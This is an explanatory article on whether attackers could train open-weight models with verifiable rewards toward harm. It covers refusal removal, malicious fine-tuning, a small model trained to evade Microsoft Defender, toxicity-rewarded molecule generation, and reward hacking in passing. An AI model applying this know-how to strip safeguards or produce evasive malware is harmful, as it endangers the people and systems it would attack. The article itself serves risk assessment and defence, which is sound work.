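# Could attackers train open-weight AI models with their own reward signals?

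## What does it mean to build a reward signal for a model?

A large language model computes its answers from its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss. It tells users that they can run the models on their own machines and fine-tune them, which means training them further on material the users choose. Many of the best-known commercial models are closed. A customer of a closed model sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, but never receives the weights.

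A company that keeps its model closed can watch for abuse, block accounts, and fix a weakness for everyone at once, because all use passes through it. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model in private, and the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. The developer can't take the model back either. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it and share it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes open models itself. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* likewise grants that determined attackers could fine-tune the models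 towards harm, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

Modified copies also spread, so one person's harmful modification can reach many users who couldn't have made it themselves. However, Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise. They expect the risk from frontier models to come mostly from well-resourced actors.

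### Training by example and training by result

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of good answers. The trainer collects questions with full written answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce those answers. A person or a stronger model has to write the answers first, which limits the supply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds that a model that copies human reasoning can do no better than the humans who wrote the examples.

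In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward signal. For chatbots, it has often come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This suits qualities like tone or helpfulness, where no single answer is right.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the second model with a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The model receives a reward only if it did. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open models, introduced the name. Its training set held 29,946 questions. Roughly 15,000 were mathematics questions, for which responses were compared with the known final answer. The rest tested whether the model followed precise instructions, using a check written for each instruction.

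Building a reward signal means gathering tasks and writing a check that can tell success from failure on them. The trainer doesn't have to know how to do the tasks. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking a model for a small program that computes Fibonacci numbers. The verifier runs the program on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the right values. Many different programs would pass, and the trainer doesn't need to have written any of them. RLVR therefore needs a way to check answers but few example answers, so it might interest an attacker who has no worked examples for the model to copy.

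### One training step, worked through

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question that Lambert uses, "What is the sum of all the prime numbers below 20?", and two of them reach the correct answer, 77. Of the other six, one counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, another forgets 19 and gets 58, and the rest make other mistakes. The verifier ignores the reasoning and compares only the final numbers with 77, so the two correct attempts receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0.

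The training method now has to turn these rewards into changes to the parameters. The method that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from an earlier paper by the company, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each attempt with the others at the same question. The result of the comparison is the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

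*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same calculation for a verifier that, as here, returns only 0 or 1. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically are from that mean. Two rewards are 0.75 above it and six are 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

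The sign of an attempt's advantage determines whether the update makes that attempt more or less likely, and the size determines how strongly. Here, the update shifts the model's parameters to make the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, with each correct attempt having three times as much influence as each wrong one. As Lambert explains, every word fragment in an attempt gets the same advantage. The calculation doesn't identify which step earned the reward, so if a correct attempt included a pointless detour, the update strengthens the detour as well. A cap limits how far a single update can move the model, and many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

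The same formula gives quite different numbers when the model is better or worse at the question:

| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

When only one attempt in a group succeeds, that attempt has the strongest influence on training. Lambert treats this as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation, and some researchers omit the division for that reason. But omitting it reduces the influence of questions that only one attempt gets right, and these may be the hard ones from which the model has most to learn.

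The top row matters most for misuse. If all eight attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question, however much computing time the attempts took. RLVR can make an occasional success frequent, but only once the model has produced a first success.

### Few questions, very many attempts

RLVR can work with very little training material. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem. The model's score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on about 1,200 problems.

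This shows that a trainer can manage with few questions, but the headline number overstates the method's benefit. Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems, much of the gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form, which also accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from the full set. They also got a rise of 27.4 points with no reward for correctness, using only a training term that encouraged more varied output. The single problem was also fairly easy, and the model could usually solve it before training. Almost every problem they tried worked as the single example. The exceptions were problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward, which is consistent with the top row of the table.

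Training on one question can still take a lot of work. The model made more than a million attempts at the problem before it began to overfit, meaning it fit the one example in ways that no longer made sense as reasoning. More generally, Lambert writes that supervised fine-tuning usually passes over its examples once or twice, whereas RLVR can revisit the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. The scarce resources are the computing power to generate the attempts and a verifier that can check them quickly enough.

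### Removing refusals and adding skill

Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests. An attacker who has the weights can train a model to stop declining them, which is called refusal removal and doesn't teach the model new skills. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Capability training, by contrast, makes a model better at a task, harmful or not. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In that work at OpenAI, they trained gpt-oss to maximise its harmful capabilities, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning.

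Refusal removal and capability training can both use reinforcement learning, which makes them easy to confuse. To remove refusals, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its general abilities. But this reward doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. A broken exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) gets the same reward as a working one. Only capability training needs a reward tied to real success, which requires someone to build a verifier for the harmful result itself.

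Test scores also mix the two effects. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so any version that answered would have seemed much more skilled. To isolate the effect of capability training, a study has to start its comparison from a model that already complies. Capability training also doesn't have to look malicious, because dangerous skill could arise as a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work, as Wallace and colleagues note.

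### How researchers count successes

Much of the evidence on hacking skill comes from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises in which the player breaks into a purpose-built system or solves a puzzle to recover a hidden string of characters. They suit RLVR because success can be checked by comparing the player's answer with the correct string. Skill at these exercises may not fully carry over to real systems, which are larger and messier.

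Researchers often report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task a quarter of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Pass@8 is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a success, but pass@1 is more relevant if the first failure would raise an alarm.

Nobody knows a model's true success rate, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting the observed success rate into the simple formula gives figures that are too low on average. Their alternative takes n attempts, of which c were correct, and asks how often a random selection of k from those n would contain no success:

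pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the eight attempts at the prime-number question, with two correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15 ÷ 70, or 79%, while the simple formula would give 68%. The estimate holds only if the attempts are independent draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that this condition is broken when people count the test cases within one submission as separate attempts.

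Pass@k also helps show what training has changed. *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the model's most common answer was right more often afterward, but pass@k did not improve. The training had apparently made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve in several tries, without enabling it to solve new ones. For an attacker who can retry freely, that kind of improvement mostly saves time and computing costs.

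### From malware classifiers to reasoning models

Security researchers used verifier-like rewards for a harmful goal before anyone did so with language models. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a small program, with no language ability, that was trained to choose from a fixed list of changes to malware files. The program earned a reward when a classifier that labels Windows files as malicious or harmless passed the altered file as harmless. The researchers wanted to find and repair weak spots in such classifiers.

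The training achieved very little. In tests on up to 200 unseen files each, the trained program got 24% of a broad malware collection past the classifier, against 23% for changes chosen at random. For ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, the figures were 12% and 9%. With so few files, differences of that size could easily be chance. The reward was also based only on whether a file escaped detection, without checking that it still worked. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files, two failed to run properly. The evasive ransomware was of some use to defenders, since retraining the classifier on it cut the later evasion rate from 12% to 8%.

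Language models made this approach more promising because they can write whole programs and arguments, while the 2018 system could only pick from a list. From 2022 onwards, several groups trained them on checkable answers, but at a smaller scale than later systems. Lambert credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use the approach successfully, and suggests that earlier models were not capable enough for it to work. OpenAI kept o1 closed, but DeepSeek published R1's weights and described the method in January 2025, after which RLVR on open models became widely known.

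*DeepSeek-R1* describes a preliminary version called R1-Zero, which received no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage of training. Simple rules rewarded it for correct final answers and for following the required layout. Its accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided a learned judge for these tasks because it had seen such judges lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Other developers followed quickly, and Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models for 2025, 24 of which came with open weights.

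The models are available, and the method is public and can work very well for mathematics. Could an attacker download a model, replace the check for 77 with a program that confirms that an exploit works or that a file goes undetected, and end up with a more dangerous tool than attackers already have?

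## Which harmful results can a computer check?

RLVR requires a score for every attempt, and one training run can include many thousands of attempts. Mathematics problems are easy to score because the trainer already has the answers. Harmful results vary much more in how easily a computer can check them. A computer can confirm within seconds that an exploit works on a particular program, but it can't confirm that a newly designed molecule is poisonous.

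### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but a finished grid is trivial to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general. Preparation can make a task easier to check, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes a thorough set of tests.

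Wei's "verifier's law" holds that how easily people can train AI to do something is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". It also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: the verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
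- Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Graded reward: it is easy to rank several solutions to one problem from better to worse.

When a task meets these conditions, training can make many updates, and each one carries a lot of information. Wei thinks this is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

The fifth condition is relevant to the problem of the first success, because a graded check could still pick out the least bad of eight failures. Wei concedes that most benchmarks don't meet this condition, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems. Averaging gives a finer score for the model as a whole, but it doesn't help with a single problem where every attempt fails.

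Despite its name, verifier's law is a rule of thumb. Wei doesn't define a unit of verifiability or give measurements to support the word "proportional". The main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to mark are unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with.

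Alperen Keles, a blogger whose writing on verification Wei recommends, raises the stronger objection that even a perfect check may not help a learner, because what matters is whether the verifier can recognise progress. Multiplying 101 by 103 confirms that they are factors of 10,403, and the same check works for numbers with hundreds of digits. But checking a wrong guess at the factors of a huge number doesn't show how wrong it is, and no known pattern makes the search practical. Much of today's cryptography relies on this difficulty. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states more formally that even when every question in a task has exactly one right answer, finding it may be computationally intractable.

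Wei's fifth condition partly answers this objection, because factoring fails it. The prediction that AI will solve everything solvable and easy to verify is harder to defend, since it leaves open which tasks are solvable. An attacker needs a working verifier for RLVR, but having one doesn't guarantee that the model will learn. For example, it is easy to verify that a key breaks well-designed encryption, but a nearly correct key scores no better than any other wrong key.

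### How five harmful tasks compare

Harmful tasks meet the five conditions to very different degrees:

| Result to check | Objective truth | Speed | Scalability | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit works | Yes | Fast | High, on the attacker's own copies | Good on a copy, less certain on a real target | Mostly pass or fail |
| A file escapes detection | Yes, for one product at one time | Usually fast | Depends on access to the product | Fair: verdicts change, and the file may no longer work | Mostly pass or fail |
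| A software flaw is real and serious | Partly: a crash is clear, its importance often isn't | Fast for crashes, slow for importance | High for crashes, low for expert review | Poor without a working demonstration | Partly: severity ratings need judgement |
| A biological result | Yes, after an experiment | Slow | Low | Often poor | Often, since experiments give measurements |
| A chemical result | Yes, after someone makes and tests the substance | Slow, though predictions are fast | Low, though high for predictions | Varies between tests, and predictions can mislead | Yes |

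Of the harmful results, exploits come closest to mathematics problems in how easily a computer can check them. An exploit lets someone do something that a program should prevent, so a computer can test whether that thing happens. The security researcher Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, calls exploit development "the ideal case" for large-scale automation. Heelan had two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, try to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The models worked as agents, using software tools and working through many steps on their own. They produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. They solved most of the challenges in under an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

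Heelan didn't train the models, but the experiment shows that an automatic check can guide a long search for an exploit without human help. RLVR needs the same kind of check. However, the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS, and the models might have succeeded far less often against them.

Boyi Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, based mainly at Princeton University, go further than Heelan. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), they write that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". This fairly describes the CTFs in their experiments, but not the search for new flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. While staff were validating and submitting the first flaw, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A computer can easily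 detect a crash, but not every crash is useful to an attacker. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk and sorted through them. The 112 reports included 22 security vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience when it searched its own research platform for weaknesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that having models read the source code seemed to need the least effort and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical". But an experienced engineer found that many of those problems were less serious than the model had suggested, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Sorting the reports took so much expert time that this became the most labour-intensive approach. In its own trials of frontier models in cyber defence,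 the UK government likewise found that agents report possible flaws much faster than people can validate them.

AISI got clearer results when its agents had to act on a running system, because a successful break-in proves that a weakness is real. A computer can therefore check a reported flaw by testing whether an exploit for it works, but only if the model is skilled enough to exploit what it finds. Anthropic's model wasn't. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it turned its Firefox discoveries into a working exploit only twice. Later models are better at this.

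### Why laboratory results make poor rewards

In biological and chemical work, the result to check is physical, so someone has to make a sample, run a test and measure the outcome. Each step takes staff, materials and equipment. *From Algorithms to Assets*, a review of AI in drug discovery, describes conventional toxicity tests on cells and animals as expensive and time-consuming, and says they can give contradictory results in different species. Even a completed test may therefore not establish how a substance would affect people.

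Results can also differ between laboratories. *In silico drug discovery pipelines targeting antibiotic resistance* lists several causes, including the test design, the growth medium, the bacterial strain and the outcome measured. A model trained on such results could receive a high reward in one laboratory and a low one in another for the same proposal. Repeating each test would reduce the noise but multiply the cost.

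The number of tests is probably the greatest obstacle. The single-problem mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues used more than a million attempts. A laboratory that could test 100 samples a day would need about 27 years to run a million tests, and more than three months to run even 10,000. An attacker with a laboratory might still use a model for advice or test a few of its best suggestions, but that is very different from training the model on laboratory outcomes.

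Researchers therefore often use written questions, which a computer can mark at once. Wallace and colleagues used such question sets when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to maximise its biological capabilities. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or computed tasks may not predict whether someone can complete the work in a laboratory. A model may also have seen similar questions during its original training, which would make it look more capable than it is.

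### A computed score in place of the real result

Another way to avoid the laboratory is to have a computer predict the outcome and use the prediction as the reward. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published the best-known example in 2022. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company that used software to design possible medicines. The software normally penalized candidates for predicted toxicity. For a talk at a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers rewarded it instead.

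According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software generated 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new. The software predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Nobody made or tested any of them. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about what they had already done and decided not to narrow down the list, even by computer.

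The computed score was fast, took little computing power and was graded, so it met three of Jason Wei's conditions very well. It's much less clear that it met the condition of low noise. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the score tracked toxicity to some extent. But predictions for new molecules depend on the data behind them, and *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of AI in drug design, finds that such predictions often generalise poorly because the data are sparse or biased. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes, probably rightly, that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system towards harm, and how many candidates it could then produce, but not that those candidates were actually toxic.

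Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that a quick supply of hazardous candidates could still speed up weapons development. These views are compatible, because a list of candidates could save time for a group that can already make and test them but be of little use to anyone else.

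There is a simple way to estimate what a computer loses by relying on an imperfect score. Suppose that a model makes N attempts and the attacker keeps the one with the highest score. If the correlation between the score and the real quality is ρ, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, then under standard statistical assumptions:

average gain in real quality = ρ × average gain with a perfect score

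*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) confirms this in a simulation. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 4,096 attempts gave 50.2% of the gain from a perfect check. More attempts increase the gain but not that percentage. Training can do worse, because reward hacking can raise the score while the real quality falls.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* therefore adds a requirement to Jason Wei's list: a verifier should stay accurate even when a model is heavily optimized to pass it. According to the paper, verifiers that meet this requirement and take few resources to run exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Exploits belong to the second group, but toxicity predictions don't fit any of the three.

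### Unlimited retries or a single chance

Even a good verifier is of limited use to an attacker who can consult it only once. The Princeton team calls settings that an attacker can reset "non-stateful" and those in which earlier actions have lasting effects "stateful". An attacker trying to work out how a program on their own computer operates can restart it after a failed attempt and try again from the same point. They can't reset a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords, because each failure uses up a chance and may warn the owner.

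The Princeton team therefore measures success by pass@1 in settings that an attacker can't reset. This simplifies things, because many logins allow a few failed attempts, but it captures the main difficulty.

Training can partly get around the limit because it happens before the attack. An attacker might study a target, build an imitation, train a model on it and then use the model once on the real target. The Princeton team includes this possibility in its threat model, and found that a little training on practice CTFs improved a model's results on other CTFs. How much the training helps in a real attack depends on how closely the imitation resembles the target. A widely used program is mostly the same on the attacker's machine as on the victim's, apart from its version and settings. A company's internal network is much harder to copy because an outsider doesn't know what's in it.

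Heelan divides hacking along similar lines. An attacker can develop an exploit offline and use it later. But breaking in, moving between machines, keeping access and taking data all require some exploration of the live network, where one wrong action may lead defenders to throw the attacker out.

Long operations make this much harder. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, the model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, and any failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. If the attacker could retry each failed step once, it would be about 92%. Real steps aren't independent, and many failures go unnoticed, but the example shows why a model that looks very capable in an exercise that can be reset may be unreliable in a real intrusion.

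Heelan suggests tracking whether this obstacle is weakening by watching companies that try to automate the maintenance of large computer systems, where mistakes such as deleting the main database can also be irreversible. Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If general-purpose models can do it unaided, they can probably also do more of an intruder's work.

### Who controls the verifier

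*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, observes that the source of a judgement determines what the verifier costs, how often a trainer can use it and how much its score can prove. The same holds for hacking, where attackers can judge for themselves whether an exploit works. Anyone with a copy of a program can test exploits on it in private, as often as their computing power allows, and its developer can't see or stop them.

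Detection is different because a security vendor decides what its product flags. An attacker may be able to buy and install the product, but the vendor can change the product's verdicts at any time, and many products send suspicious files back to the vendor. The attacker also needs a second check to confirm that the file still works. The reward in the 2018 experiment by Anderson and colleagues did not include one.

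Criminals were renting this kind of verifier long before language models became useful to them. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* describes websites that let customers test malware against real antivirus tools for more than a decade. Such services charged between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wanted. The FBI linked one of the sites to the Ryuk ransomware group and to at least 37 other investigations. In May 2025, US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four of the sites' domains.

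The case shows that vendors were far from having full control over their verdicts. But a service that charges per test suits someone checking a few files better than someone whose training run needs thousands of verdicts. The service also gave the police something to seize, but they have no comparable way to stop people from testing exploits on their own computers.

### From a test lab to a defended network

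A verifier checks only the conditions its builder included. Both Firefox exploits from Anthropic's experiment worked in a test version of the browser. The researchers had removed some of its security features, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a successful exploit can do. The verifier correctly classified the exploits as successful, but Firefox's normal protections would have stopped these attacks.

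Tests on whole networks have a similar weakness. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the closed Anthropic model, from April 2026, was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. However, the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May a model had completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, but AISI still couldn't tell whether such attacks would succeed against defended company systems.

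Other researchers have added defences to their tests. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some contained security software or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. The best of six AI systems, based on GPT-5.5, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after an attacker has gained a foothold, and 46.3% with detailed hints. The systems sometimes got past the security software, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. The researchers could reset the networks between runs, which an attacker can't do to a real victim's network.

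*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on active defenders. The researchers ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two of the networks, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, a defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. Most of the researchers work for security companies, which have an interest in showing that such defences work. The paper also reports that when a smaller model defended the company network, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

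Defences on a real system can also miss attacks. AISI searched for weaknesses in a cloud platform that had the same detection systems as the version its researchers use every day. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step route to other people's data for less than £150 in usage costs. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, and a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal.

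This unevenness makes stealth difficult to reward. In a training exercise, the attacker can count alerts only from the security tools included in the exercise. In someone else's network, the attacker usually can't see the alerts. If nobody responds, the defenders may not have noticed the intruder, or they may be watching to find out what the intruder wants. An attacker could train against copies of common security tools, but would still have to guess how a particular company has configured them and how its staff would respond.

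The targets also change. In the next version of Firefox, Mozilla fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, and security vendors update their products continually. A trick that a model has learned against one version may stop working after the next update, and the attacker would then have to train the model again. A model that has become better at finding and exploiting flaws in general would keep most of its value, because an update removes only particular flaws.

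## What have small teams achieved?

In *Training Specialist Models*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Kyle Avery described training a small open-weight model to write malware that a commercial security product would miss. Avery works for Outflank, a company that tests organisations' defences against advanced attacks. The project is probably the closest public example of replacing the check on a mathematics answer with a check on a harmful result. Most other small-team work comes from universities, which have mainly trained models on security exercises.

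### A model trained against a commercial detector

In *Training Specialist Models*, its notice for the talk, Outflank argued that large AI companies apply verifiable rewards mainly to widely useful skills such as mathematics and programming. It said they neglect niche tasks, including some they forbid customers to attempt, such as evading security products. Outflank thought small teams and independent researchers could fill this gap. Avery wanted to know whether a small model trained for one such task could beat much larger general models at it.

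The model had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek's R1. Its reward depended on the response of Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a product that companies use to detect malicious files and behaviour on their computers. The first, supervised stage of training took 13 hours on eight H100s, a processor widely used for AI, and cost about $250. Reinforcement learning took another 56 hours on eight H100s and cost about $1,100. Together, the two stages used 552 GPU-hours (hours of running one processor). Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* gives a slightly higher total cost of $1,500 to $1,600 and reports that the project took Avery about three months. A specialist's pay for three months would be far more than the cost of training.

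The finished model evaded Microsoft Defender in about 8% of attempts. ITC.ua's *AI has learned to write malicious code that bypasses Microsoft Defender* reports that the successful files bypassed it completely. Anthropic's Claude succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, and R1 in about 1% or less.

Avery estimated that before training, the small model wrote working malware perhaps once in a thousand tries, and that none of it evaded detection. Those rare working files still gave the training something to reinforce. Avery concluded that RLVR doesn't need a dataset of examples. This is true of the reinforcement stage, but the supervised stage came first, and the reported success rates don't show how much each stage contributed.

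### What an 8% success rate is worth

A tool that fails 92% of the time would be a poor choice for someone with a single chance. But malware authors can test a file before they use it, so 8% is the chance that one draft passes the test, and an attacker can discard the drafts that fail. If the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − 0.92^k, and the first success takes 12.5 drafts on average. The same calculation for a model with a 1% success rate gives:

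| Drafts | Chance of at least one success at 8% | Chance of at least one success at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 8 | 49% | 8% |
| 28 | 90% | 25% |
| 230 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The weaker model needs about eight times as many drafts to reach the same point. For an attacker who can write and check drafts cheaply, the training therefore mostly saved time and money. The saving could be substantial, since each draft from a 7-billion-parameter model takes far less computing power than one from R1. A small model is also easier to run privately.

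This calculation uses assumptions that favor the attacker. Drafts aren't fully independent, and the 8% average might come mostly from easier requests, in which case more drafts of a hard request might never succeed. The attacker also needs private access to the security product to check each draft.

The 8% figure is uncertain. Windows Central doesn't give the number of test attempts. If there were 100, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. It's also unclear how much effort went into getting good results from the larger models, which had no special training for the task. Those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and general models have become much better at security work since then.

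Avery trained and tested the model against the same product, so the reported results don't show whether the model's files would get past other companies' products or later versions of this one. They also don't cover a real intrusion, where the attacker's later actions could raise an alarm even if the first file did not. Still, the model clearly learned something, unlike the program in Anderson and colleagues' 2018 experiment, which barely beat random changes.

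Outflank also planned to release the model at the time of the talk. Anyone who downloads a finished specialist model avoids the computing cost and the three months of work.

### Eight GPU-hours at Princeton

Prompting can matter as much as training. Wei and colleagues, the Princeton-based team, compared several ways of improving the hacking skills of an open model with 32 billion parameters, only one of which changed its weights. They wanted to show that developers should assess what attackers could turn a model into, as well as the original model. They gave the model no help from experts or stronger models, and their budget was eight H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36.

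Within this budget, performance on InterCode CTF rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. This is one of the easier tests of hacking skill, since its challenges come from a competition for high-school students. The comparison also mixes two measures. The baseline of 0.58 was the average success rate for a single attempt, whereas the best results counted a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

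Retries alone can produce a gain of this size. An increase of 40% would take the score from 0.58 to about 0.81. If every challenge had the same 58% chance of success, allowing a second attempt would raise the score to 1 − 0.42², or about 0.82. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so a second attempt would help less, but an attacker who can retry freely could make more than two attempts.

The researchers tried five kinds of improvement:

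- repeating the attempt from the start
- allowing more steps within each attempt
- revising the prompt after each failure
- training the model on its own successes
- redesigning the workflow, meaning the order in which the model plans, reasons and uses tools

More attempts and more steps both helped, but with diminishing returns. In long attempts, the model often got stuck repeating one command. The largest gain came from having the model look at its failed attempt, rewrite the task instructions and try again. This solved more challenges than plain repetition, with only one extra response per attempt and no training.

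For the training experiment, the researchers ran the model once on each of 54 practice challenges, kept the 33 successful runs, and trained the model on them with supervised fine-tuning. They used the verifier to select examples for the model to copy. This is simpler than RLVR, in which the model also learns from failed attempts.

Fine-tuning on only 33 examples improved the model's results on 36 test challenges that it hadn't trained on, and it beat the original for every number of attempts tested. Training for twice as long raised its single-attempt score on the practice challenges, but its solutions became less varied and it did worse on both the practice and the test challenges when it had many attempts. Longer training would therefore reduce the benefit of retrying, though an attacker with only one attempt might accept that.

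Training is thus most attractive where retries are impossible, but it takes more work at the outset because an attacker has to collect practice tasks, run the training and test whether it helped. Wei and colleagues concluded that with a small budget, the greater risk comes from methods used during the attack itself, most of which need a setting that can be reset. The exact ranking of the methods is less certain because it rests on one model and 36 test challenges, each worth almost three percentage points.

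### Reinforcement learning on security exercises

The Princeton team left reinforcement learning for later work, but other university groups had begun to use it. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used two H100s to train an 8-billion-parameter open model for penetration testing, which they describe in *Pentest-R1*. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

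The training had two reinforcement stages. In the first, the model received rewards for matching the steps in more than 500 expert walkthroughs of hacking exercises. In the second, it worked on CTFs itself and received rewards according to the results. The researchers tested several versions of the model on two sets of exercises, AutoPenBench and Cybench, and counted an exercise as solved if one of three attempts succeeded:

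| Training | AutoPenBench, out of 33 | Cybench, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs only | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on live CTFs only | 3 | 4 |
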